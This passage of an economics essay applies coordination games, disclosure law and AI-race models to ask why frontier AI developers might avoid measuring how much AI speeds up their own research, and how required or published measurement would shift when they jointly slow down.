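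According to *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* (Morris and Yang, 2021), whether this can happen depends on how hard it is to tell nearby states apart. The entropy cost ignores the distance between states, so telling 0.59 from 0.61 is as easy as telling 0.1 from 0.9. Morris and Yang prove that if such fine distinctions are easy, every threshold between the two extremes becomes an equilibrium as the cost of information falls towards zero. If nobody can separate neighbouring states perfectly, all equilibria converge on one threshold, which in the slowing game is T, the same as with a flat prior. This second result also needs a mild condition, that shifting attention slightly from one part of the range to another doesn't abruptly change the cost.

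An example in Morris and Yang (2016), *Coordination and the Relative Cost of Distinguishing Nearby States*, shows when players would accept a blurred instrument. It defines an instrument's sharpness, k, as the fastest rate at which a player's chance of acting rises with the state, θ. At k = 4, a developer's chance of slowing climbs from 0 to 1 as θ rises by a quarter. A perfectly sharp instrument costs 1, and one with sharpness k costs 1/k^γ less. At γ = 0.5, choosing k = 100 saves a tenth of the cost of perfect sharpness, but at γ = 2 it saves only a ten-thousandth. Blur also causes mistakes, and the loss from them is proportional to 1/k. Some blur is always worth accepting when γ is below 1, but players choose perfect sharpness when γ is 1 or more.

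Suppose T = 0.6, every developer's instrument has a sharpness of 4, and they all expect the slowdown to hold above 0.2. Each aims its instrument near 0.2, but slightly above it, because joining a failed slowdown costs more than missing a successful one. When all of them do this, too few slow at 0.2, and the slowdown really holds only above

(4 × 0.2 + 0.6)/5 = 0.28.

If developers expect a threshold of 0.28, the true threshold is 0.344, and each further round moves it a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.6. If they start by expecting 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.84 and then continues towards 0.6. If the instruments were perfectly precise, the threshold would stay wherever developers expected it to be.

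Rigos (2022), in *Discontinuous and continuous stochastic choice and coordination in the lab*, tested this theory with pairs of subjects playing an investment game. Each player chose a cutoff on a screen, and the state then appeared as a dot. Some subjects could still see a line marking their cutoff, so they could tell exactly which side the dot was on. The others had to judge by eye. Those without the line behaved on average as the single predicted equilibrium requires. Those with the line came closer to the equilibrium that pays both players most, and the results did not support the multiple equilibria that the theory allows. This is mildly encouraging for developers, since more precise measurement seems to have helped people coordinate well. But the game was simple, with only two players, and neither could take the lead from the other.

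### Which assumptions fit the measurement of speedups

Developers already get some evidence at no extra cost, from daily work and from records they keep for other reasons. Collecting a little more often adds little cost, as Szkup and Trevino assume, because a company that already logs its agents' hours can easily log a few more things. But developers can learn little about the research speedup itself from these records. They would learn more from a randomised trial, but a trial has a large fixed cost. It is therefore plausible that developers would all go without trial results, but much less plausible that they would all go without usage statistics.

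It is also doubtful that the free evidence is good enough to satisfy the second assumption. METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong everyday impressions of a speedup can be. If the free evidence is poor enough, the proof that there is only one equilibrium no longer applies, though the small responses calculated above suggest that the model would often still have just one.

The evidence is clearer that nearby states are hard to tell apart. The intervals in METR's second trial were far too wide to separate a time saving of 10% from one of 12%, and errors in converting a speedup into a value of θ would add to the uncertainty. Morris and Yang also cite experiments in which people judge whether a screen shows more red balls or more blue ones, and find it harder when the numbers are close. Measuring a speedup seems to be a similar task, which favours a single threshold over many.

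A developer could try to avoid an imprecise measurement by looking for a yes-or-no milestone, such as a model that can replace a junior researcher. But people still disagree about whether a model near the milestone has reached it. Anthropic's staff, for example, at first gave differing answers about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher.

Morris and Yang's theorems describe what happens as information becomes very cheap. They help predict where well-informed developers would slow down, but they can't rule out that some developers would find a trial too expensive and never run one.

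Developers' attention to a published measure can depend on how much attention others give it. Hellwig and Veldkamp consider players who decide how much of the same newspaper to read. A page that everyone else has read helps a player predict both the others and the state, while a page that nobody else has read helps only with the state. At r = 0.5, the shared page is worth four times as much. Many different amounts of reading can then be equilibria, because a player who reads less than the others misses the more valuable shared pages, and one who reads more gains only the less valuable unshared ones. If developers want to match each other's pace, they may follow METR's task horizons closely because everyone else does, or neglect a better measure because everyone else neglects it.

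Developers might also try to learn what their rivals know. Denti's *Unrestricted information acquisition* (2023) allows players to do this. Morris and Yang explain that allowing it brings back the single threshold when there are finitely many players and information has Yang's entropy cost. Under that cost, becoming completely certain is never worthwhile, so players always leave some room for error and never coordinate perfectly. With a continuum of players, multiple equilibria return because the crowd's behaviour can reveal the state exactly. The finite case is closer to frontier AI.

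*Sequential Information Acquisition* (2026) points out that most of these models also give all players the same initial beliefs, and therefore the same motive to learn. Developers probably differ in both. A developer that thinks slowing down alone might well be worthwhile has a reason to test regardless of what the others do. If its rivals expect it to act on a strong result, testing becomes more valuable to them as well. A single worried developer could therefore end mutual ignorance, but only if it would actually slow down.

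Developers' behavior so far doesn't settle the question. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a trial, which could mean that each is waiting for the other, or that a trial is too expensive to be worth running even after a rival has run one. The two companies probably published their September 2026 figures too close together for one effort to have prompted the other. It would be better evidence if one of them ran a trial and others followed.

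### Ignorance that spreads without a price

All the explanations so far assume that developers would accept the truth if it were free and came with no obligations. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) shows how a group can avoid bad news even then, because the truth is unpleasant to know and other people's ignorance can make it more unpleasant. The players in its model don't need to coordinate their actions, and they have no private signals that could lead them to copy each other.

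In his main model, members of a group work on a joint project and all see the same news about it. After bad news, each can face the facts and stop, or forget the news, stay hopeful and keep going. If the project is still useful to the group after bad news, other members' denial does some good, which makes the news less painful and each member more willing to face it. If carrying on does harm, other members' denial makes the future look worse and pushes each member towards denial as well. Bénabou calls this Mutually Assured Delusion.

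He gives an exact condition for realism and denial both to be equilibria. Let the project be worth G after good news and −L after bad news, let q be the prior chance of good news, and let w be the share of each member's payoff that depends on the others. Both can be equilibria, for some middling weight on hopeful feelings, if

(1 − q)(G + L) < wL.

If G = L = 2, w has to be above 0.4 when q = 0.8, and no value of w is large enough when q = 0.5. Collective denial therefore needs a hopeful story that was plausible to begin with and people whose outcomes depend heavily on one another.

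Bénabou also has a version in which people choose whether to learn the news at all, which is closer to a developer deciding whether to measure. Its players would rather find out late than early, because they dislike living with a known bad prospect. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that self-acceleration is harmless. If it is harmless, developers race and get 0, and one that slowed would lose 1. If it is dangerous, each gets −2 even if both slow. Racing lowers a developer's payoff by another 1, and its rival's racing lowers it by another 6. An uninformed developer races, because racing is more likely to raise its payoff by 1 than to lower it by 1. A prospect of x, once known, feels like x − 0.05x². Finding out does not itself lower a developer's payoff. The table gives a developer's expected payoff.

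| | Rival finds out | Rival stays ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finds out | −0.66 | −3.36 |
| Developer stays ignorant | −0.94 | −3.06 |

Each developer prefers to find out if its rival finds out and to stay ignorant if its rival stays ignorant, so there are two equilibria, one where both find out and one where both stay ignorant. An ignorant rival will race in the dangerous case whether or not the developer knows of the danger. Knowing would lead the developer to slow down, which would raise its payoff by 1, but it would also know for certain that it faced a payoff of −8. Without the dislike of early bad news, finding out would be better by 0.3 whatever the rival did.

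This game has no coordination problem over slowing, because a developer that knows self-acceleration is dangerous gains by slowing whatever its rival does. That is the main difference from the example with the priced test, where a developer ignores the test because it could do nothing useful with the result, and would take it if it were confident that its rival would act. In this game, even a free test changes nothing. Bénabou proves that players in the ignorant equilibrium would pay to avoid the news, and would pay more the more the others' ignorance harms them. Compulsory testing could help them, since each is willing to know once the other knows.

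A developer that doesn't measure its own speedup because of the price would read a free report on it, but one in Bénabou's equilibrium would rather not. However, a developer might also turn down free evidence because it is worried about obligations or its rivals' reactions.

Bénabou's evidence for his mechanism comes mostly from studies of individuals. He cites experiments in which people adjusted their beliefs less after bad news about their own IQ than after good news, and some paid not to learn their exact score. He also cites a study of managers in the mortgage securities business, who were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. He acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated thinking in a whole firm or market.

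AI developers' public behaviour is mostly evidence against collective denial. Executives talk openly about the danger, and employees have petitioned for a framework to slow down, which people in denial together would be unlikely to do. But someone can accept a danger in general and still avoid learning that it has arrived, and a measurement of self-acceleration might show that it has. Bénabou's model also predicts that attitudes to bad news spread from leaders to staff, because leaders' mistakes hurt staff more than staff's mistakes hurt leaders. If a company's leaders didn't want to know, its researchers would be less inclined to find out, even with the data in front of them.

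## Why a developer might refuse even free evidence

Bénabou's players avoid bad news because they dislike living with it. A developer without such feelings would have no reason to refuse free evidence if it decided alone and could ignore the result. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a person who decides alone never does worse, on average, with a more informative test than with a less informative one.

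Test A is more informative than test B, in Blackwell's sense, if adding random noise to A's results would reproduce B's. Statisticians call this garbling. Anyone who has A's result could add the noise and make the same decision they would have made with B, so A must be worth at least as much.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that self-acceleration is strong, and rivals don't matter. Slowing down gains it 4 if self-acceleration is strong and loses it 3 if not, while racing yields 0 either way. Without a test, the developer races and gets 0. A perfect test raises its average payoff to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and a test that is right 80% of the time raises it to 0.54. If the test is right only 60% of the time, acting on it would lose 0.12 on average, so the developer ignores it and still gets 0.

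Blackwell's result doesn't rank every pair of tests. Adding noise can't turn a staff survey into a randomised trial, or a trial into a survey, so which is more useful depends on the decision. A developer can't ignore a test when other people react to what the developer knows, or when a pledge or a law forces it to act.

### When others know that you know

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) point out in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* that when a game has several players, extra information can move the equilibrium for or against the player who gets it. In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, Liu gives an example with two players, one of whom can learn the true state for free. If that player stays ignorant, it makes a single compromise move, the other player responds in a way that suits both, and each gets a payoff of 2. If it learns the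 state and the other player knows this, it will tailor its move to the state, so the other player protects itself and each gets 1. If it learns the state while the other player wrongly believes it is ignorant, it gets 3.

So the player gains from having the information but loses when the other player knows it has it. If the secret got out with probability λ, the expected payoff from learning would be 3 − 2λ, and the player would refuse free information only if λ were above one half. A developer whose researchers often leave for rivals might think that probability is quite high.

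Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, proves that a player cannot end up worse off in equilibrium when only its own information improves. The proof puts the situations with and without the information inside one larger game with incomplete information, because Neyman argues that it is a mistake to compare the equilibria of two separate games. The result fits Liu's example, in which the harm comes from changing what the other player knows as well.

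Players must also share some interest for ignorance to be useful. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, better information cannot hurt the player who gets it, because that player can still use a strategy that guarantees its old payoff. Two developers competing for a fixed prize, with no shared danger, would therefore have no strategic reason to refuse free evidence.

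Evidence about a rival's choices can hurt too. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) discusses two firms that choose how much to produce. In the textbook version, costs are zero and the price is 1 minus total output. If neither firm sees the other's choice, each produces 1/3 and earns 0.11. If one commits first and the other sees it, the first produces 1/2, and the second's best response is to produce 1/4 and earn 0.06. The second firm would be better off if it couldn't see the first firm's choice and the first firm knew that. Similarly, a developer known to track its rivals closely might encourage one of them to commit to racing, leaving the developer to adapt.

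### Findings that force a stop

A developer can also lose from evidence because of its own promises. Suppose that measuring its speedup would help a developer plan its hiring and computing, a benefit worth 1. It has pledged to stop training if the speedup turns out to be above a certain level. It puts the chance of that at 0.3, and a stop would cost it 5. Even if the test is free, it is worth

1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5,

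so the developer refuses it. It would accept the test only if the chance of a triggering result were below 0.2.

The 5 must represent a loss that the developer would not choose to accept. If a high result would persuade the developer to stop anyway, the pledge gives it no extra reason to avoid measuring. A pledge therefore deters measurement only if it demands more than the developer would do voluntarily, which is also the only way it can change what the developer does.

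Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, contained a pledge of this kind. It committed Anthropic to hold back development if a model crossed a danger threshold, such as the one for doubling the pace of AI progress, and adequate safeguards were not ready. A high test result would thus have forced a stop only if the safeguards were missing. If the developer in the example thinks there is an even chance that they will be missing, the expected loss from testing falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the test is worth 0.25.

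Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy that month. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the developer in the example puts its chance of having such a lead at 50%, the expected loss falls again, to 0.375, and the test is worth 0.625. By this reasoning, the rewrite made measuring more attractive to Anthropic and a high result less likely to cause a slowdown. It may also have given the company a reason not to look closely at the size of its lead, though nothing public suggests it has avoided doing so. Anthropic published its index of AI-led research seven months later, which fits the argument, but its models had improved so much by then that it might have started measuring anyway.

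The older policy also had a rule that encouraged testing. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. If safeguards are missing, a developer under such a rule loses 5 for certain by refusing the test and only 0.5 on average by taking it. The developer therefore has a reason to run any test that can return the answer "below", but little reason to make the test more precise. That might explain why the lowest answer in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 was coarse, though this is only an inference.

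The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required a halt only at its most extreme level of AI self-improvement, defined as fully automated research or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. At the "High" level below it, OpenAI asked only for stronger security, much as Google DeepMind's framework does. If the developer in the example lost 1 to extra security after a finding, instead of 5 to a stop, the free test would be worth 0.7.

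Security measures can also hinder a developer's work. OpenAI accepted a large cut in the computing power going to Astra-class models when it moved work on Astra to high-security environments, and it later published the size of the cut. This is at least one documented case of a developer acting on evidence that made its work harder. But the evidence was about hacking, and a developer may be more reluctant to learn something that would restrict all of its research.

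*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify other developers, who would pause work on similar models too. Under such a pledge, rivals would not gain ground during the pause, so a finding would set the developer back less. If the loss from a stop falls from 5 to 2, the test in the example is worth 0.4. Avoiding tests would also protect a developer less, because a rival's finding could stop its work anyway.

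Alaga and Schuett still expect some developers to skip evaluations, because companies want to release models quickly and testing takes time. Their prediction is based on delay rather than fear of the results. They suggest whistleblower programmes and an outside body that could read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. These measures would reveal a company's decision not to run a test, but it would be harder to discover that nobody had ever proposed one.

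### Duties to disclose what you know

Governments often require companies to report what they know about their products' risks. In 1985, the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that this requirement can leave the public less informed. In their model, a seller can test its product's quality for free, and buyers cannot see whether it has done so.

Suppose a free test would show whether an AI developer has its self-acceleration under control, and the chance of a good result is 0.7. The developer's standing with investors, customers and officials is worth 10 to it after a good result, 2 after a bad one, and 8 if everyone believes it has not tested.

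If developers have no duty to report, a silent developer cannot prove that it hasn't tested. Outsiders know the test is free, so they assume the developer got a bad result and hid it, and they put its standing at 2. The developer therefore tests and publishes any good result, averaging 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Outsiders could not reasonably assume that nobody tests, because a developer could then test in secret, publish only good results, and average 9.4.

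If the law makes developers report any result they have, and is enforced, outsiders can infer from a developer's silence that it has no result. Its standing is then worth 8, more than the 7.6 it would average by testing, so it doesn't test. The developer prefers having this duty to not having it, because the duty makes its ignorance believable. This depends on a bad result hurting the developer enough to outweigh the gain from a good one.

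In a 2012 article, the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed companies that must pay to learn about their products' risks. If companies know the same amount either way, compulsory disclosure is better for consumers, because companies must reveal bad news. But companies that may keep bad news to themselves have more reason to investigate the risks in the first place, so voluntary disclosure can be better overall.

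Suppose the test in the example costs 1. Some developers now find it too expensive, so outsiders treat silence as only a mildly bad sign and value a silent developer at 7. A developer that may hide a bad result gains 0.7 × (10 − 7) = 2.1 by testing, which is more than the test costs. A developer that must report every result loses 0.4 by testing, even before paying for the test.

Both results hold only if outsiders can believe that the company doesn't know. They would not believe that a company whose researchers use AI all day has no idea whether it helps them, and a duty to report usage statistics would probably not stop a company collecting them. But outsiders would readily believe that a company had never run a randomised trial. A duty to report known speedups might therefore discourage the most informative kind of measurement while getting companies to disclose the least informative kind.

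Liability for harm can have the same effect. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that racing on is dangerous, and the law holds a developer liable only if it knew of the danger. A developer that doesn't know pays nothing. One that knows would owe 5 in damages if it raced on, so it slows down instead, at a cost of 3. Learning whether racing is dangerous therefore costs 0.9 on average, and the developer will refuse a free test unless the result has some other use worth more than that.

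Negligence law often covers dangers a company should have known about as well as those it knew about. Under that standard, the ignorant developer expects to pay 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so it will want the test result, which saves it 0.6. This holds only if a court can decide what a careful developer would have measured. Without an accepted method, a company could argue that trials are unreliable and quote METR's doubts about its own trials. Courts also tend to look at what other companies do, so if no developer runs trials, it is hard to call any one of them careless for not running one. No court appears to have ruled on this for research speedups, so the argument rests on general legal principles.

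### What rivals do with the result

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known paper to conclude that ignorance makes an AI race safer. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

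The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas, for two teams that regard a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster.

| μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only endanger a win it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting corners. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind. When teams are less hostile to each other, making capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. For example, if a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own and μ is 1, the risk is 56% with private knowledge and 42% with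 public knowledge.

The information in this model is about who is likely to win, not how dangerous the technology is. Measuring a speedup gives a developer some information about both. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Measuring its speedup would remove part of a developer's ignorance.

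Both teams would prefer that neither knew its capability. At μ = 2, each team's average payoff is 0.50 if neither knows its capability, 0.33 if each knows its own, and 0.29 if everything is public. But on its own, neither team would refuse the evidence. We can see this by applying the model's assumptions to a team that can learn its own capability in secret. If its rival stays ignorant, learning raises the team's average payoff from 0.50 to 0.52. If its rival learns too, learning raises it from 0.28 to 0.33. Each team therefore takes the free evidence whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had taken it. They could avoid this only by agreeing not to measure, and neither could check that the other was keeping the agreement.

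The claim that publicity is dangerous depends on small leads deciding the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) assume that the chance of winning rises with the lead, at a rate they call decisiveness, rather than that the highest score always wins. When decisiveness is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. In their illustration, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and rivals are nearly as hostile as the model allows, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the harm from close rivals cutting corners. Teams that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as teams that do.

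Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans could see they were close behind, and they sped up a delayed satellite programme to launch four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and had six weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals to follow. These cases help explain why a government or a company would hide a capability, but South Africa had no reason to be ignorant of its own progress. The paper also gives only one case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information, so the cases illustrate the theory without testing it.

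Evidence of danger could also speed up a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a limited AI disaster that teaches competitors how harmful a full catastrophe would be. In its model, the catastrophe hurts the leader and the follower equally, so its size doesn't affect whether a competitor prefers to lead or follow. The exception is a competitor that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, because a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to lead.

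Suppose success is worth 10 to the leader, deploying costs 2, and each competitor thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. The advantage of leading over following is then

0.6 × 10 − 2 + (0.6 − 0.5) × D,

where D is the cost of a catastrophe. The advantage is 5 if D is 10, and 9 if D is 50. At a D of 50, the leader expects to lose 16 and the follower 25, so both do terribly, but the worse news has made each more eager to go first.

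This argument is about disasters, so extending it to measurements of self-acceleration is an inference. It also assumes that a rival will deploy in any case. The paper's literature review cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the decision before a race has started and find that joint restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

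Other models support openness. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make joint restraint harder, but their result depends on firms being able to respond to each other. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety once and cannot respond, so information can help a team see when cutting corners is to its advantage but cannot deter anyone from doing it. Gan goes further in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. That requires sharing the discoveries themselves. Rivals would learn from a published speedup figure that a lab was moving fast, but the figure would not help them keep up.

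Ignorance about rivals has also driven a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which went ahead partly because the American government didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." The project's physicists did examine unwelcome evidence. Edward Teller feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. The team did enough calculations to judge the danger improbable, then went ahead with the test.

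### Warnings that rivals don't believe

A developer that found strong evidence of danger might want to share it so that everyone would slow down. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two obstacles prevent this. Each of the two labs fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a risk threshold for acting. A lab that shares only its most alarming evidence also loses the other's trust.

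The loss of trust follows from how a rival should update its beliefs. In an invented example, a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that self-acceleration is strong, and it will join a slowdown only if its estimate rises above 43%. The first lab has a test that is right 80% of the time. If the rival trusts the lab to report its results honestly, a warning raises the rival's estimate to 63%, and the rival slows. If the rival suspects that the lab would turn half of its reassuring results into warnings, the same warning raises the estimate to only 39%, and the rival races, even if the lab reported its result honestly.

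According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. A lab that measures far better than its rivals may therefore persuade none of them, so it would pay less for evidence meant mainly to influence them. A lab that has set a very high threshold for acting would also get little use from the evidence. These are reasons not to fund a test, but they don't explain why a lab would refuse a free one.

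### Why a developer might want a high number

Fear of the result is only one possible motive, because a high speedup can also benefit the company that reports it. Investors may conclude that the company is about to pull ahead, researchers may want to work where progress is fastest, and governments may take its views more seriously. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the September 2026 calls to pace AI development have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. If they are right, a high speedup could also help incumbents by making intervention look urgent.

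A developer that overstated its speedup to impress investors might spur its rivals to move faster, as Soviet boasts about missiles spurred the United States. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The Americans could not check the claim, believed that they were behind, and built as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

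A developer can both fear triggering a pledge and want publicity. The developer in the earlier example gains 1 from better plans and has a 0.3 probability of losing 5 to its pledge. If a moderate or strong result, which has a probability of 0.8, also brings publicity worth 2, the test is worth 1 + 1.6 − 1.5 = 1.1, so the developer no longer refuses it. A measure that impressed outsiders but had no bearing on the pledge would be worth more, at 2.6.

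That prediction matches some of what developers have published. Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's count of agent hours measures the quantity used in the companies' safety thresholds. But overall acceleration is much harder to measure than agent hours, so the same pattern would appear if both companies had simply published what they could count.

The public record shows only conditions that could produce motives for avoidance, such as pledges with triggers and rivals who watch each other closely, not the motives themselves. We know of no case of a frontier developer turning down a measurement of its speedup because it feared the result, though outsiders would seldom learn of such a refusal. The publicity motive is also an inference, and a desire for publicity alone would not explain why both companies published caveats about their own figures.

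## How required measurement moves the slowing threshold

A government could overcome developers' reluctance to measure how much AI speeds up their research by requiring them to do it. A rule that only requires developers to report results they already have can discourage measurement, but a measurement requirement prevents them from choosing not to know. Developers would then know more, though they might not slow down earlier. The effect on the slowing threshold depends on what they believed beforehand and who sees the results.

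### Results that only the developer sees

The simplest mandate sets a minimum precision for measurements and lets each developer keep its result private. In the threshold model, this has the same effect as voluntary measurement, lowering the threshold if the developers' shared prior makes them sceptical and raising it if it makes them alarmed.

A mandate can make developers spend much more on measurement while lowering the threshold only slightly. If it raised the precision of the earlier mild sceptics (T = 0.6, prior mean 0.3, prior precision 1) from 4 to 7.1, their threshold would fall from 0.68 to 0.66. On the invented cost schedule, each would spend about 4% of the sum at stake on measurement instead of 1%.

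A national law may not reach every developer. The threshold equation of Szkup and Trevino can model partial coverage because it allows developers to have different precisions. If all the sceptics have a precision of 1, the threshold is 0.81. A law that raises the precision of half of them to 16 lowers the threshold to 0.71, and one that raises the precision of all of them lowers it to 0.63, so covering half the industry has slightly more than half the effect. Even developers outside the law slow on a signal of 1.48 instead of 1.67, because they know that their better-informed rivals are now more willing to slow.

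All these effects come from the shared prior, and they shrink as it becomes less precise. If the sceptics' prior had a precision of 0.25 instead of 1, raising everyone's private precision from 1 to 16 would move the threshold only from 0.64 to 0.61.

### When measuring again changes nothing

Liao and Szkup study the extreme case, in which players have a flat prior and so no shared view. Each player gets one private signal free and then decides whether to pay for a second before acting. In the slowing game, suppose T = 0.5, both signals have a precision of 4, and the second costs 5% of the sum at stake. Developers whose first signal is between about 0.26 and 0.74 pay for the second. The rest are confident enough to act at once.

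Liao and Szkup prove that the threshold doesn't depend on the cost of further signals, their precision or how many are available. In the slowing game it always equals T. A mandate that made every developer take the second measurement would therefore not change the threshold.

This is because developers change their minds in both directions after a second measurement. Suppose θ is exactly at the threshold of 0.5. Half the developers have a first result above 0.5 and plan to slow. If all of them then measure again for free, an eighth of all developers switch from slowing to racing, and another eighth switch from racing to slowing. Half still slow, which is just enough for the slowdown to hold. At a higher price, fewer developers measure again and fewer change their minds, but equal numbers still switch each way.

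Equal numbers of developers change their minds in each direction, even when the groups planning to slow and to race differ in size. At T = 0.6, a developer needs a first result somewhat above the threshold before it will slow, so in the borderline case 40% plan to slow and 60% plan to race. A free second measurement changes the minds of 30% of those planning to slow and 20% of those planning to race, which is 12% of all developers each way. Those planning to slow change their minds more often because their first results were too high, and the second tends to correct that.

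To encourage slowing, a government might refund the price of the second measurement to developers that go on to slow and give nothing to those that race. The refund makes a developer that has measured twice a little readier to slow. But it also encourages developers that were already going to slow to check again, and some of them get a low result and race. Liao and Szkup prove that no refund based only on what players do moves the threshold. With a flat prior, the share of developers that slow in the borderline case depends only on a developer's payoffs after a very low first result, when it races and gets 0, and after a very high one, when it slows and gets 1 − T. Subsidies for measurement don't change either payoff.

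Extra measurement still helps developers avoid mistakes. At T = 0.5 and θ = 0.8, where the slowdown holds, 73% of developers slow if they measure once and 80% if they all measure twice. At θ = 0.2, where the slowdown fails, the share of developers who slow and regret it falls from 27% to 20%. The public benefits because more developers slow when self-acceleration is strong, even though the extra measurement doesn't change when the slowdown holds.

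The result depends on the flat prior. With an informative prior, Liao and Szkup find that the second signal moves the threshold in the familiar directions. They argue that a weak prior suits the uncertain periods before a crisis. It might also suit AI developers, who have seen plenty of published figures on how much of their research AI does, but none on θ, which is how many companies would have to slow for a slowdown to work. If their shared view of θ is that vague, a private mandate would hardly move the threshold.

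### Publishing the results

In the model, a published measurement becomes part of the shared prior. Szkup and Trevino prove that, for T = 0.5, a more precise prior makes success less likely if its mean is below one half and more likely if its mean is above one half. The table shows the size of this effect when developers' private results have a precision of 4.

| Shared estimate of θ | Precision of shared evidence | Slowing threshold | Chance that a slowdown holds |
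|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.55 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.13 | 87% |

These changes are far larger than any that private measurement produced, and they go in the opposite direction. A publication that confirms sceptics' doubts makes each developer more confident that θ is low and that its rivals think so too.

A published measurement can also contradict what developers believed. Suppose they start with an estimate of 0.3 and a precision of 1, and a regulator publishes a measurement with a precision of 3. If the result is 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.87, but if it is 0.7, the shared estimate becomes 0.6 and the threshold falls to 0.23. Publication therefore has a large effect on when developers slow, but averaged over all possible results, the chance that a slowdown holds rises only from 40% to 41%.

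Publishing an official figure also affects how carefully developers measure for themselves. Szkup and Trevino prove for T = 0.5 that more precise public information leads players to acquire more private information if the prior mean is close to one half, and less if it is far from it. At a shared estimate of 0.5, raising the shared precision from 1 to 4 increases the value of an extra unit of private precision from 0.0080 to 0.0099. At 0.3, it cuts the value from 0.0077 to 0.0027. Developers that had read a reassuring official figure would have much less reason to check it, so a regulator that publishes might also need to set a minimum standard for private measurement.

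### When publication leaves the outcome open

Publishing a very precise figure can remove the single threshold. By the condition given earlier, private evidence with a precision of 4 guarantees one equilibrium only while the precision of shared evidence stays below √(2π × 4), or about 5. The published figure can therefore be only slightly more precise than each developer's own result before this guarantee is lost.

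Suppose T = 0.5, the shared estimate is 0.5, and shared evidence has a precision of 16. The threshold equation becomes

Φ[8(θ* − 0.5)] = θ*,

which has three solutions, one almost at 0, one at 0.5 and one almost at 1. If developers expect the lowest, each slows unless its own result is below −2. If they expect the highest, each races unless its own result is above 3. With a typical measurement error of 0.5, hardly any developer gets such a result when θ is 0.5, so their own measurements would hardly matter.

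The middle solution wouldn't last. If developers expected a threshold of 0.49 instead of 0.5, their choices would produce a true threshold of 0.48. If they then expected 0.48, the true threshold would fall to 0.45, then 0.39, and so on towards 0. If they instead expected a threshold slightly above 0.5, it would move towards 1.

With the same precisions, the problem arises only when the shared estimate is between about 0.25 and 0.75, where the equation has three solutions. Above that range, the only threshold is near 0, and below it, the only threshold is near 1. A regulator could therefore predict what developers would do if the estimate fell outside the range, but not if it fell inside.

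A regulator that wanted to publish precise figures and keep a single threshold would also have to improve private measurement. The limit on shared precision rises with the square root of private precision, so shared evidence with a precision of 16 requires private evidence with a precision of about 41, ten times the level in the example. Developers that all use one prescribed instrument might never reach a precision of 41, because their shared bias would limit their precision however much they spent.

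Several equilibria might still be better than a single bad one. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) applies the same model to political revolt. In the paper, people who share a grievance but have no public sign of how widespread it is don't revolt unless conditions are extreme. A precise public signal makes a joint revolt possible again. Similarly, sceptical developers with a threshold near 1 would almost never slow down on private evidence, but a strong publication could give them an equilibrium in which they do.

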